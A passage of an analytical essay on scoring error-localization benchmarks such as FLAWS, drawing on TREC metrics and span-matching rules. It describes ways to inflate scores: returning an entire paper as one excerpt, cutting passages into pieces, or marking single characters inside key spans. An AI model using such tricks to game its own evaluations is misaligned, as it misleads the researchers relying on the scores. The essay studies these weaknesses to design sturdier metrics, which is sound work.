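The published example suggests that the word limit did not work as described, at least for this paper. All four of Gemini's excerpts exceed the 42-word limit, ranging from about 65 to 85 words. Five of Grok's seven also exceed it, and the longest has about 95 words. Grok's seven excerpts total about 435 words, slightly more than the 420 words that ten excerpts of the maximum length would contain.

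The models may have ignored the instruction, or the prompt may have given a higher number than the published key implies. Two models from different companies exceeded 42 words in nine of eleven excerpts, which makes the second explanation plausible. The extra length did not help here, since all nine were misses. The one hit, Grok's quotation of the altered formula, has only about 39 words.

A scoring program could enforce the limit by cutting each excerpt at the last permitted word, as NIST did with summaries. This would sometimes remove the faulty sentence from an excerpt that began too early. Rejecting overlong excerpts would be stricter, since a correct answer one word over the limit would earn no credit. Cutting seems better for a test of error finding, provided the prompt states that words past the limit will be ignored.

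## Requiring the excerpts to be ranked

Even with limits on number and length, a model's tenth excerpt can count as much as its first. FLAWS and the early TREC question-answering tracks therefore also asked for answers in order, with the best first. Researchers can then score a single run at every depth, from the first excerpt alone to all ten. The results are not quite what separate runs would give, since a model told to return only three excerpts might choose them more carefully than the first three of ten. Ranking also lets researchers give less credit for hits near the bottom of the list.

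### Reciprocal rank and average precision

TREC's 1999 score, which gave less credit the further down the first correct answer came, is the *mean reciprocal rank*. If the first correct answer to question i is in position rᵢ, and there are n questions, then

mean reciprocal rank = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n,

where a question with no correct answer adds zero.

Suppose a planted error has two passages in its answer key, and a model returns five excerpts. The third excerpt quotes one of the passages, the fifth quotes the other, and the other three match neither. For this paper, accuracy at 1 is 0, accuracy at 5 is 1, and the reciprocal rank is 1/3. If the model had put its third excerpt first, accuracy at 5 would still be 1, but accuracy at 1 and the reciprocal rank would both rise to 1.

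The second hit has no effect on any of these scores. Teufel (2007), in *An Overview of Evaluation Methods in TREC Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, lists this among the weaknesses of reciprocal rank. *Average precision*, a common score for document search, does count later hits. It takes the precision of the list down to each new key passage, adds these values, and divides by the number of passages in the key. If the key has R passages and the model finds m of them, in positions r₁ to rₘ, then

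average precision = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + m/rₘ) / R.

In the example, this is (1/3 + 2/5) / 2, or about 0.37.

Reciprocal rank suits FLAWS better than average precision, because one correct passage is enough to lead a reviewer to the error. Average precision would also depend on how many passages the planting model listed in the key. A single hit in first place would score 1 if the key had one passage, but 1/6 for the paper on reviewer collusion, whose key has six.

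### What late guesses earn

Adding excerpts at the bottom of a list never lowers its reciprocal rank. If the list already has a hit, the position of the first hit stays the same, and if it has none, the score is already zero. Average precision cannot fall either, even though it is calculated from precision, because a miss only reduces the credit for hits below it. Filling every slot is therefore still the best strategy for maximizing either score.

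However, the reward for doing so is much smaller. If a list has missed so far with probability q, and one more excerpt would then be a hit with probability p, adding it in position r raises the expected reciprocal rank by

q × p / r,

compared with q × p for accuracy. Take the earlier illustration in which Gemini adds six random blocks to each of its lists, and one block in 100 is in the key. Accuracy at k = 10 rises by 4.8 percentage points. If the blocks take positions 5 to 10, the mean reciprocal rank rises by only 0.802 × 0.01 × (1/5 + 1/6 + … + 1/10), or about 0.007. On a 100-point scale that is 0.7 points, a seventh of the gain in accuracy.

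Reciprocal rank also equals accuracy averaged over reviewers who stop reading at different points. With ten slots, half of these reviewers read only the first excerpt, a sixth stop after the second, a twelfth after the third, and so on, with the remaining tenth reading all ten. If the first hit is in third place, the reviewers who stop after one or two excerpts miss it. The other 1 − 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 find it, which matches the reciprocal rank.

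### Ordering questions by confidence

In 2002, TREC systems gave only one answer per question, so there was no list of answers to rank. Instead, each system ordered the 500 questions by its confidence in its answers, from highest to lowest.

That year's *confidence-weighted score* takes the share of correct answers among the first i questions, for every i from 1 to the number of questions Q, and averages these shares:

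confidence-weighted score = (c₁/1 + c₂/2 + … + c_Q/Q) / Q,

where cᵢ is the number of correct answers among the first i. The table shows three systems that each answer two of five questions correctly.

| Answers, most confident first | Share correct so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong | 1, 1, 2/3, 2/4, 2/5 | 0.71 |
| right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5 | 0.55 |
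| wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right | 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/5 | 0.13 |

All three have an accuracy of 40%. A random order would score 0.40 on average, so the first two systems were better than chance at identifying which of their answers were right, while the third was more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones.

In *TREC2002 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and colleagues describe two real runs that differed mainly in how they estimated confidence. Both searched the web as well as TREC's documents, and gave a web answer higher confidence if it appeared often in Google's search summaries. The first run also used the type of question, while the second checked whether a separate search of TREC's documents had produced the same answer. The second answered slightly fewer questions correctly (28.4% against 28.8%) but had the higher confidence-weighted score (0.499 against 0.468).

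With a perfect order, the second run would have scored 0.641. If a system answers a share a of many questions correctly, its best possible score is about a × (1 − ln a). The correct answers come first and contribute a in total. The share of correct answers so far then falls with each wrong answer, and these falling shares contribute about a × ln(1/a). Ordering can therefore more than double the score of a system that gets 28% of its answers right.

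Ranking can also reverse a larger difference in accuracy. In *Evaluating the Evaluation*, Voorhees reports that one run scored higher than another despite answering 19 fewer questions correctly (54.2% against 58.0%).

The highest-ranked answers affect the score most. With 500 questions, a correct answer in first place adds about 1.4 points out of 100, while one in last place adds 0.0004. Under plain accuracy, each adds 0.2. A dispute between assessors over a system's most confident answer therefore matters seven times as much as it would under plain accuracy. Voorhees found that system rankings were somewhat less stable under the new score when the assessor changed. She also estimated that two runs had to differ by at least 0.07 before there was less than a 5% chance that a different set of questions would reverse their order. The two BBN runs differ by only 0.03.

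The score did not discourage guessing, either. Voorhees notes that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "don't know". Systems could return "NIL" to indicate that the documents contained no answer, but this earned credit only when it was true, as it was for 46 of the 500 questions. Otherwise NIL scored zero, the same as a wrong answer. According to Teufel, plain accuracy became the main score in 2003.

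FLAWS has models rank excerpts only within each paper, so its scores don't show whether a model is more confident about some papers than others. An editor with hundreds of submissions would want to know that. If models also rated their confidence in each paper's top excerpt, those excerpts could be ranked and scored in the same way across all 713 papers.

### How the order of the FLAWS models changes with k

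The table ranks the five models by accuracy at each depth. The last column estimates their mean reciprocal rank. Xi and colleagues do not report this measure, but their accuracy figures limit it to a fairly narrow range. For example, a paper that counts as a success at k = 3 but not at k = 1 has its first hit in second or third place, so its reciprocal rank is 1/2 or 1/3.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 | Mean reciprocal rank (estimated) |
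|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st | 0.15–0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 2nd | 2nd (tie) | 3rd | 3rd | 0.12–0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 5th | 0.10–0.12 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 4th | 2nd (tie) | 2nd | 2nd | 0.12–0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5th | 5th | 4th | 4th | 0.09–0.11 |

As k increases, Gemini, which gives short lists, falls from third place to last, while DeepSeek, which gives long lists, rises from fourth to second. Reciprocal rank reduces the effect of list length but does not remove it. GPT 5's accuracy at k = 10 is twice Gemini's, but its mean reciprocal rank is only about one and a half times as high.

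The order at k = 1 depends on very few papers. The first excerpt was a hit on 64 papers for GPT 5, 63 for Grok, 47 for Gemini, 42 for DeepSeek and 37 for Claude. A difference of five papers out of 713 could easily be due to chance, so Gemini's lead over DeepSeek is weak evidence that its first choices are better. At k = 10, by contrast, DeepSeek leads Gemini by more than 100 papers.

Xi and colleagues recommend Grok over DeepSeek when reviewers have little time, and GPT 5 or DeepSeek when they have more. Their figures support choosing Grok only for someone who reads one or perhaps two excerpts, because DeepSeek is level with Grok at k = 3 and 6.8 points ahead at k = 6.

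In the smaller test on computer science papers outside machine learning, even first place changed, from DeepSeek at k = 3 to GPT 5 at k = 10. However, DeepSeek's lead over GPT 5 at k = 3 was only about six papers.

### One score for all depths

To get a single ranking, Xi and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression at each k from 1 to 10. It estimates the probability P that a model finds an error from two things, which model is searching and which model planted the error:

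ln(P / (1 − P)) = −3 + b + c.

Here b is the searching model's coefficient at that depth, and c adjusts for the difficulty of the errors. The value of c is 0 for errors planted by Gemini and about −0.5 for those planted by GPT 5, which are harder. The −3 is an arbitrary constant that keeps the models' coefficients positive. For example, DeepSeek's coefficient at k = 10 is 2.56, which gives a probability of 39% for Gemini's errors and 28% for GPT 5's.

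The regression leaves out cases where a model searched for its own planted errors. Unlike the raw accuracies, it is therefore not distorted by the unequal sizes of the two sets of errors or by any advantage or disadvantage a model has in finding its own errors. Xi and colleagues then averaged each model's ten coefficients and repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the papers to get 95% confidence intervals.

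| Model | b at k = 1 | b at k = 3 | b at k = 6 | b at k = 10 | Average over k = 1 to 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 0.83 | 1.73 | 2.33 | 2.76 | 2.10 | 1.93–2.29 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.90 | 1.71–2.08 |
| Grok 4 | 0.82 | 1.54 | 1.84 | 1.98 | 1.68 | 1.48–1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.47 | 1.26–1.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.64 | 1.41 | 1.01–1.84 |

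The average doesn't show that the order of the models changes with k. It ranks DeepSeek above Grok, although Grok is well ahead at k = 1, and Claude above Gemini, although Gemini is ahead at k = 1 and k = 3. It also combines different kinds of errors. For errors in algorithms and proofs, Grok's average is slightly higher than DeepSeek's (1.51 against 1.42), though the intervals overlap.

Averaging over k doesn't correct for list length, either. Gemini's median list ends at four excerpts, so in six of the ten regressions most of its lists have already ended while others continue. Gemini's interval is the widest because the regression excludes its own 448 errors, so it is rated only on GPT 5's 265.

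Xi and colleagues compare their method to mean average precision, which also combines results from several depths, but the two treat late hits differently. Giving every k the same weight is like assuming that a tenth of reviewers stop after each excerpt. If the ten accuracies were averaged this way, a paper whose first hit came fifth would score 0.6, because it counts as a success at six of the ten depths. Its reciprocal rank is 0.2, and so is its average precision if the key has one passage. Equal weights therefore give more credit to padded lists than either of those measures does.

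The regression coefficients partly offset this by magnifying differences at low accuracy. A rise from 5% to 10% adds as much to a coefficient as a rise from 40% to 58%. This magnification makes the average harder to interpret, because it no longer corresponds to the share of errors that any group of reviewers would find. A benchmark could instead weight the accuracies by how far reviewers read, if someone measured that.

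### Ranking by seriousness

For a TREC question, the ideal ranking clearly put the answer most likely to be correct first. In the FLAWS prompt, Xi and colleagues instead ask for the most serious errors first, while their introduction describes a ranking by the chance that an excerpt contains a major error. The two rankings can differ. A model might be 30% sure that a proof is wrong, which would invalidate the paper, and 90% sure that an experiment uses an unfair comparison, which might also lead to rejection. Ranking by seriousness would put the proof first, even though the unfair comparison is more likely to be a major error.

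Both orders can also put the planted error below a real weakness. In the collusion paper, Gemini and Grok chose the same passage from the original text as their first excerpt, which counted as a miss. In that passage, one of the datasets did not record who wrote which paper, so the researchers picked three reviewers at random from those with a conflict of interest for each paper and treated them as its authors. They also generated artificial scores for how well papers matched reviewers. A reviewer could reasonably object to this passage. Grok put the planted error, an altered formula, sixth, for a reciprocal rank of 1/6.

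Grok's order is defensible but probably not the best. The original researchers disclosed their artificial data, and most of Grok's other misses were also simplifications they stated openly. The altered formula undermines the paper's main claim, so an expert who understood its effect would probably put it first. Grok may have detected an error in the formula without working out the consequences.

The planted errors are meant to be serious, since each one targets a main claim. Human annotators checked 118 of them and judged 110 valid. The other eight restated assumptions, reframed simplifications or pointed out limitations the paper already had, and a model would be right to rank those low. The ranking also assumes that each planted error is worse than the paper's other flaws, which remains untested because the annotators judged only whether each error was valid.

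The published accuracies suggest that the models' rankings contain little information about where the planted error is. For the papers on which each model had a hit, the table shows how often its first excerpt was a hit. The last column shows roughly how often this would happen if the excerpts were in random order and each list had exactly one hit.

| Model | First excerpt was a hit | Random order, one hit per list |
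|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 17% | 13% |
| Grok 4 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 26% |

GPT 5 and Grok do almost twice as well as a random order, and the other three models do only a little better than random. These comparisons may overstate how well the models rank their excerpts, because many errors have several key passages. If successful lists contained two hits on average, the random figures would roughly double and exceed the actual figure for every model. Shuffling each model's excerpts and scoring them again would give the correct comparison.

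A result close to random could mean that the models cannot distinguish their good excerpts from their bad ones, or that they rank real weaknesses in the original paper above the inserted errors. To help separate these explanations, researchers could also run each model on the original paper, remove the excerpts it returns for both versions, and keep the rest in order. If Grok's first five excerpts on the collusion paper appeared in both lists, the altered formula would move from sixth place to first. This would at least double the cost, and each original paper would need several runs because a model can return different excerpts each time.

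## What counts as a match, and how cutting up excerpts exploits it

Limits on the number and length of excerpts are only as effective as the rule for what counts as a match. Some rules accept an excerpt far longer than the key passage. Others give separate credit for each piece of a correct answer, so a model can raise its score by cutting its excerpts into smaller ones.

### Counting word edits

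A correct quotation in FLAWS rarely agrees with the answer key word for word, because LaTeX and PDF text differ and models make small copying mistakes. Xi and colleagues therefore measure how close the wording is. They count the fewest words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other, a number called the Levenshtein distance. The similarity is then

similarity = 1 − (word edits) / (words in the longer passage).

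An excerpt is a hit if its similarity to a key passage is above 0.5. Identical passages have a similarity of 1. If a 50-word excerpt contains all of a 40-word key passage, removing the other ten words takes ten edits, so the similarity is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8.

Xi and colleagues considered other measures. Comparing meanings would let a model match the key by quoting the wrong passage, because a paper often makes the same point in several places. Comparing characters would penalize small differences in formatting. Comparing sets of words would ignore their order, so "algorithm A is better than B" would match "algorithm B is better than A" perfectly.

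Counting word edits lowers the score of that last pair, but two replacements in six words still give 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, which is a hit. Xi and colleagues set the threshold of 0.5 by hand on a few examples. It could also let a model score a hit with a sentence about the wrong dataset, since a results section may describe two datasets in nearly the same words.

### Why a whole paper would match

This similarity falls as an excerpt gets longer. An excerpt of n words that contains a 50-word key passage scores 50/n, so it is a hit only if it has fewer than 100 words. A 10,000-word excerpt would need 9,950 deletions and score 1 − 9,950/10,000 = 0.005.

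Xi and colleagues then add a step that removes this protection. The scoring program splits the excerpt and the key passage into sentences, compares the whole of each with every run of consecutive sentences in the other, and keeps the highest similarity. This is meant to be fair to models that quote a sentence too many or too few. But if the key passage consists of whole sentences, one of the runs in the 10,000-word excerpt is the key passage itself, and the similarity rises from 0.005 to 1.

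A model could therefore return the entire paper as its first excerpt and match nearly every key passage. Only the word limit prevents this, and most of the published excerpts for the collusion paper were longer than that limit appeared to allow.

The search also helps very short excerpts. If a key passage has ten sentences, a model can quote any one of them and score 1, even if the error is in one of the other nine.

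For a randomly chosen excerpt to match, it must fall mostly inside the key passage if it is shorter than the passage, or contain most of the passage if it is longer. In both cases, the chance of a match is roughly the longer of the two lengths divided by the length of the paper. Lengthening the excerpt therefore doesn't help a random guesser until it is longer than the key passage. After that, the chance grows in proportion to the excerpt's length.

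This matters when one long key passage raises the word limit for an error, as in the earlier example with one passage of 200 words and five of 40. If the six passages are spread well apart in a 9,000-word paper, a random 200-word excerpt has about a 13% chance of hitting one (6 × 200 / 9,000), and ten such excerpts would succeed about three times in four. With a 40-word limit, each excerpt would have about a 4% chance ((200 + 5 × 40) / 9,000), and ten would succeed a little more than one time in three, so a single long key passage can double a guesser's score.

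### The judge model and the human checks

An excerpt that fails the similarity test can still count as a hit if a judge model accepts it. The judge, a fresh copy of the model that planted the error, is told to accept an excerpt if it clearly comes from the same place as a key passage and one contains the other. Taken literally, this rule would also allow the whole paper as an excerpt, because the paper contains every key passage.

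The judge is supposed to recognize a passage that looks different in LaTeX and in a PDF, but in the collusion paper it rejected Grok's correct quotation of the altered formula. The quotation had a similarity of only 0.62, probably because the PDF text of the formula differs from its LaTeX code, and it counted as a hit through that score alone. With a longer formula and less prose around it, the same answer might have fallen below 0.5 and counted as a miss.

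Xi and colleagues chose to combine the two tests after a trial on 190 cases, each consisting of one model's list of excerpts for one planted error. They checked the lists by hand and found that 42 contained the error. Their published percentages imply these counts:

| Test | Correct lists accepted, out of 42 | Wrong lists accepted, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 33 | 15 |
| Judge model | 26 | 15 |
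| Either one | 38 | 18 |

The combination misses the fewest correct lists, but about a third of the lists it accepted (18 of 56) were wrong.

The check on the benchmark itself gave much better results. Three graduate-level machine-learning researchers labeled 285 cases from 29 papers, with two researchers assigned to each case. The two agreed on 253 cases. Among these, the automatic rule counted 68 successes, 6 of which the researchers rejected, and it missed one of the 63 successes they found. The success rate was therefore about 27% by the automatic rule and 25% by the researchers' labels.

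Part of the improvement may come from leaving out the 32 cases the researchers disagreed on, since those were probably the hardest to judge. In the earlier trial, which kept every case, the automatic rate was 29% and the true rate was 22%. The excess may be larger for GPT 5 than for other models, because its lists are longer and each additional excerpt is another chance of a false match. If the excess were the same for all models, even seven points could not explain GPT 5's 19-point lead over Gemini at k = 10.

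Both checks used ordinary answers from models that were trying to find errors. The rule worked reasonably well on those answers, but neither check tested it on a 10,000-word excerpt.

### Location without explanation

Under this rule, a match depends only on where an excerpt comes from. FLAWS prompts the model to explain the error, but gives the judge only the excerpts and instructs it not to assess whether they are wrong. A model could quote the altered formula in the collusion paper, complain that a function from 2016 is out of date, and its answer would still count as a match.

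Identifying the correct location may be enough for a model that only directs a human reviewer to the right passage. It is weaker evidence that the model could catch the error on its own, since Wang and colleagues found that a correct choice can rest on flawed reasoning.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, measured how well models locate errors separately from how well they correct them. In one part of their benchmark, HaluCheck, they planted false details in encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions, and asked 14 models to quote each false detail and correct it. On average, the models gave a correct replacement for only 47% of the details they located correctly.

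That figure probably understates how often the models understood the error. One planted error changes the nationality of the Israeli music duo Red Axes to Norwegian, and a model could recognize the error without being able to identify the duo's country. For FLAWS, a fairer test would compare the model's explanation with the one the planting model wrote when it created the error. Both explanations already exist, so this would require only another judge.

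### How halving passages nearly doubles a score

Cutting up excerpts doesn't help in FLAWS, because one hit is enough for accuracy at k and each piece would take up a slot. It did help in the 2006 TREC Genomics Track, where systems could return up to 1,000 ranked passages per question and every passage that overlapped the key counted towards the score.

The systems searched 162,259 biomedical journal articles for answers to questions such as "What is the role of PrnP in mad cow disease?" No passage could be longer than a paragraph. Expert judges marked the shortest stretches of text that answered each question. They found 3,451 of these key passages for 26 questions, or about 133 per question. Two other questions had no answers in the collection.

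Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2006), in *TREC 2006 Genomics Track Overview*, define the passage score as a variant of average precision. Each time a returned passage overlaps a key passage, the program calculates the precision so far, which is the share of all characters returned up to that point that belong to key passages. Every key passage that the system missed completely adds a zero. The score for a question is the average of these values:

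passage score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_r) / (r + m),

where r is the number of returned passages that overlap the key, p₁ to p_r are the precision values at those passages, and m is the number of key passages missed.

Ordinary average precision divides by the number of entries in the key, which a system cannot change. Here r counts the system's own passages, so a system can add good values to the average by cutting a correct passage into pieces. According to Hersh and colleagues, one group claimed that it had doubled its score by breaking its passages in half and changing nothing else.

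Suppose a question has 100 key passages. A system returns five passages that each match a different key passage, with a precision of 0.5 at each, and misses the other 95. Its score is 5 × 0.5 / (5 + 95) = 0.025. Now suppose the system cuts each returned passage in half. If the relevant text is in the middle of each passage, both halves overlap it and the precision is still 0.5 at each half. The score rises to 10 × 0.5 / (10 + 95) = 0.048, although the system has returned the same text.

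| What the system returns | Pieces that overlap the key | Precision at each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages | 5 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| The same passages cut in half | 10 | 0.5 | 0.048 |
| The same passages trimmed to the relevant text | 5 | 1.0 | 0.050 |
| The same passages cut into 200 pieces each | 500 | about 0.5 | about 0.4 |

Trimming makes the passages twice as efficient to read, but it raises the score almost exactly as much as a cut that changes nothing for the reader. All the runs with the highest passage scores in 2006 trimmed their passages, so they did make them more useful to readers. The last row uses all 1,000 slots. For comparison, the best run in 2007 scored 0.098 on this measure.

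The near doubling depends on how many passages the system missed. If a system found 50 of the 100 key passages, its score would rise only from 0.25 to 0.33. This fits the group's claim, because Hersh and colleagues note that the group's original score was low.

The track had two other scores that cutting could not inflate. One ranked whole documents, so all the pieces from an article counted as a single result. The other measured how many different aspects of the answer a system covered, and ignored passages that repeated an aspect.

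### Counting characters instead of passages

Hersh and colleagues repaired the passage score by treating each returned character as a separate document in a ranked list. The program joins the passages in order, calculates the precision at each relevant character, adds these values, and divides by the number of relevant characters in the key. Cutting a passage leaves the same characters in the same order, so it doesn't change the score. In the example, if the key passages are equally long, the five original passages score about 0.025 whether or not the system cuts them, and trimming still raises the score to 0.05.

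They tried this on the 2006 results. *TREC 2007 Genomics Track Overview* (Hersh, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) reports that they made it the main passage score the next year. The table shows how closely each version agreed with the two other scores across the 66 runs of 2007, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Correlation with | 2006 passage score | Character-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Aspects covered | 0.591 | 0.845 |
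| Documents found | 0.830 | 0.812 |

The older score is less correlated than the new one with the other measures for aspects, but slightly more correlated for documents, so the 2007 overview is only partly right to describe it as less correlated. The overview also reports the new score's correlations as R² values above 0.8, but its table contains ordinary correlation coefficients, whose squares are 0.71 and 0.66. The better argument for the new score is that, by definition, cutting up excerpts cannot change it.

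The choice of score affected the ranking of systems. The old and new versions of the score had a correlation of 0.879 in 2006 but 0.656 in 2007. One possible reason for the drop is that some groups had stopped shaping their passages to suit the old score.

Counting characters gives long key passages more weight, so finding one passage of 10,000 characters counts as much as finding fifty of 200. On a 2007 question about proteins in lupus, the key passages averaged 2,381 characters, with a standard deviation of 5,387, so a few must have been very long. Some of that text was irrelevant, because when a paragraph contained several relevant parts, the judges had to mark one continuous passage that included everything between them. In a reference list, that could include many unrelated titles.

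### Overlap, containment and intersection over union

Researchers who study false statements in model-written text must also choose a match rule. Human annotators mark the false words in an answer, a detector flags words as false, and a program compares the two sets of *spans*, or continuous stretches of text.

Under an overlap rule, sharing a single character is enough for a match. Under a containment rule, the detector's span must lie entirely inside a key span. *Intersection over union* gives partial credit instead:

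intersection over union = (characters in both spans) / (characters in at least one of them).

A fourth rule sets a minimum coverage in both directions. For example, it might require that the detector's span include at least 80% of the key span and that at least 40% of the detector's span lie inside the key span. The table applies all four rules to a 1,000-character text with one key span of 100 characters.

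| Detector's span | Any overlap | Inside the key span | Intersection over union | 80% and 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key span exactly | match | match | 1.00 | match |
| The key span plus 100 characters around it | match | no match | 0.50 | match |
| Half of the key span | match | match | 0.50 | no match |
| A four-letter word inside it | match | match | 0.04 | no match |
| The whole text | match | no match | 0.10 | no match |

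Qiu and colleagues use an overlap rule in one of their two scoring programs for HaluCheck. Under this rule, if a text contains five planted errors, one span covering the whole text counts as correct and matches all five, so precision and recall are both perfect.

Texts without errors provide some protection, because any span a model marks in them counts as a false positive. If half the texts are clean, a model that marks every text in full has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67%. The 14 real models averaged 44% with this program. Separately measuring how often a model correctly identifies which texts contain errors would reveal the trick, since this model would be right only half the time.

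For their main results, Qiu and colleagues use a judge model to decide whether a span refers to the same false content as the key. The judge and the overlap rule rank the 14 models similarly, and their F1 scores have a correlation of 0.97. Like the FLAWS checks, this comparison used ordinary answers, so it doesn't show how the judge would treat a span that covers the whole text.

### When one word is enough

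The containment rule comes from the *Span Coverage F1* score in *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026). The score's precision is the share of the detector's spans that lie inside a key span, and its recall is the share of key spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans.

They designed it because annotators often mark more text than is false. In one example, a news article says that ambush attacks were the leading cause of felonious deaths among police officers, but a model's summary gives the cause as Waze, a navigation app. The annotators marked the whole 118-character sentence, though only the word "Waze" is false. A detector that marks just that word has found the error precisely, yet its intersection over union is only about 0.03.

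Under Span Coverage F1, the detector gets full marks, but it would also get them for marking "duty" or "years" in the same sentence. The score therefore doesn't show whether a detector can identify the false word or only flags the sentence as suspect and marks a random word in it.

The rule also counts a span as a miss if it includes even one character outside the key span. This may have helped ENOKI, the authors' own detector, in comparisons with other systems. ENOKI breaks an answer into small facts and marks only the new detail in each fact that lacks support, so its spans tend to be short. On Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of model answers with human annotations, its best version scored 52.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 5.7. On another dataset, which divided the text into fixed units in advance so that span length could not matter, ENOKI led 55.1 to 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The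 datasets differ in other ways too, but ENOKI is probably better than GPT-5.2 by a smaller margin than the Mu-SHROOM scores suggest.

Two members of the ENOKI team, Belikova and Rykov (2026), later exposed the weakness in *Mycelium*, where they compared six scores on the English part of Mu-SHROOM. In one test, the "detector" returned single characters from the key spans, averaging 3.1% of the marked text. In another, they used one annotator's spans as the detector's answer and the other annotators' combined spans as the key, and selected the 376 cases where the first annotator had marked a narrower part of the same text.

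| Score | Single characters | Narrower human annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact boundaries | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| Coverage in both directions (DetEval-1D) | 0.014 | 0.281 |
| Intersection over union | 0.031 | 0.503 |
| Characters, minus a charge for extra pieces (CLEval-1D) | 0.057 | 0.605 |
| Inside the key span (Span Coverage F1) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Span Coverage F1 gives both full marks, although the single characters are useless to a reader. The other scores reject the single characters but also penalize careful people who chose narrower boundaries. Intersection over union and CLEval-1D best balance these two concerns here. Belikova and Rykov present Span Coverage F1 as a complement to such scores, and it seems safest to report it only alongside one of them.

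### Repairs that also resist cutting

Requiring minimum coverage in both directions stops a detector from matching with the whole text or with one word. It doesn't necessarily stop the detector from raising its score by cutting up spans, because many span scores calculate precision by counting the detector's spans. Suppose a detector returns two correct spans and two wrong ones, for a precision of 50%. If it cuts each correct span into five pieces, ten of its twelve spans are correct and its precision rises to 83%, while recall stays the same. This method works under both Qiu and colleagues' overlap rule and Span Coverage F1.

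Cutting up excerpts can raise the score even under DetEval-1D, which Belikova and Rykov adapted from a method for finding text in images. DetEval-1D accepts several pieces as a match if together they cover 80% of the key span, but it gives each piece, and the key span itself, a credit of 0.8 instead of 1. If a text has one key span and a detector returns that span and one wrong span, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If the detector cuts the correct span into ten pieces, precision becomes 8/11 and recall 0.8, and F1 rises to 0.76. Cutting it into two pieces would instead lower F1 to 0.64, so the reduced credit penalizes cutting only when there are few cuts.

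CLEval-1D handles cut-up excerpts better because it counts characters and subtracts one character of recall for every extra piece that matches the same key span. Cutting a 100-character span into ten pieces therefore loses nine characters of recall and gains nothing. Cuts don't change intersection over union when it is calculated on all the marked characters in a text together.

A benchmark that needs to count spans could join adjacent pieces before scoring them, but a detector could avoid this by leaving a one-word gap between pieces. The benchmark could instead pair each key span with at most one returned span and count the rest as wrong. This would penalize cutting, but it would also penalize a detector that marks two separate false details inside one long key span.

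FLAWS only needs protection against overlong excerpts, since cutting excerpts up doesn't improve a model's score on it. Xi and colleagues could keep their search over runs of sentences and require the matching run to make up at least 40% of the returned excerpt. Grok's longest excerpt for the collusion paper, at about 95 words, could then still match a 40-word key passage. A 10,000-word excerpt could not match a 50-word passage, even if the scorer never checked the word limit.

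## Charging for surplus text instead of forbidding it

An output limit does not penalize surplus text that fits within it. In FLAWS, a model that returns four careful excerpts gets no credit for leaving six slots empty. A benchmark can instead let a model return any amount of text and lower its score for the excess. This rewards short answers, and the benchmark's makers don't have to guess in advance how many errors a document contains. However, they must decide what counts as excess and how heavily to penalize it.

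### An allowance for each correct fact

Voorhees tried penalizing surplus text in her 2003 pilot on definition questions. Six research contractors submitted eight runs on 25 questions, such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" Each answer was a list of text fragments, with the most important first. The pilot set no limit on the number or length of fragments, but participants knew that irrelevant material would lower their scores.

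For each question, an assessor used the responses and a definition written in advance to list the facts that belonged in an answer, and marked as *vital* those that a good definition had to include. Recall was the share of the vital facts that a response contained. Precision was harder to measure, because assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a response. It is unclear, for example, how many facts "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'" contains.

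Voorhees used length instead. Each correct fact, vital or not, earned the response a *length allowance* of 100 characters, not counting spaces. A response within its allowance had a precision of 1. For a longer response,

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length = allowance / length.

The list for Christopher Reeve had six facts, three of them vital. One response contained two vital facts and one other, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. It was only about 170 characters long, so its precision was 1, although two of its five fragments matched nothing on the list. The allowance is generous for short facts, since the word "actor" has five characters but adds 100 to the allowance.

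The final score was the *F-measure*, which combines precision and recall:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

The parameter β is the importance of recall relative to precision. With β = 1, the formula gives the F1 score used for summaries. Voorhees set β to 5, and because the formula squares it, recall has 25 times the weight of precision in the average. The Reeve response scores 0.68.

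Voorhees calls the value of 5 arbitrary, but she favored recall because length is only a crude substitute for precision and because the assessors' overall grades, which they gave before listing any facts, had emphasized content much more than organization. The table shows the eight runs, scored with the judgments of the assessors who wrote the questions. The last column ranks the runs at the lowest β she reports.

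| Run | Average length in characters | Score at β = 5 | Rank at β = 5 | Rank at lowest β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 936 | 0.688 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 1,121 | 0.606 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 282 | 0.568 | 3 | 2 |
| G | 165 | 0.562 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 534 | 0.555 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1,237 | 0.467 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 85 | 0.349 | 7 | 6 |
| H | 34 | 0.330 | 8 | 7 |

In their overall grades, the same assessors also ranked F first and A second, with C and H last. They ranked G sixth, so a low β would have rewarded G's brevity more than they did. A heavy weight on recall was therefore a sensible choice for these responses.

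### How little the excess costs

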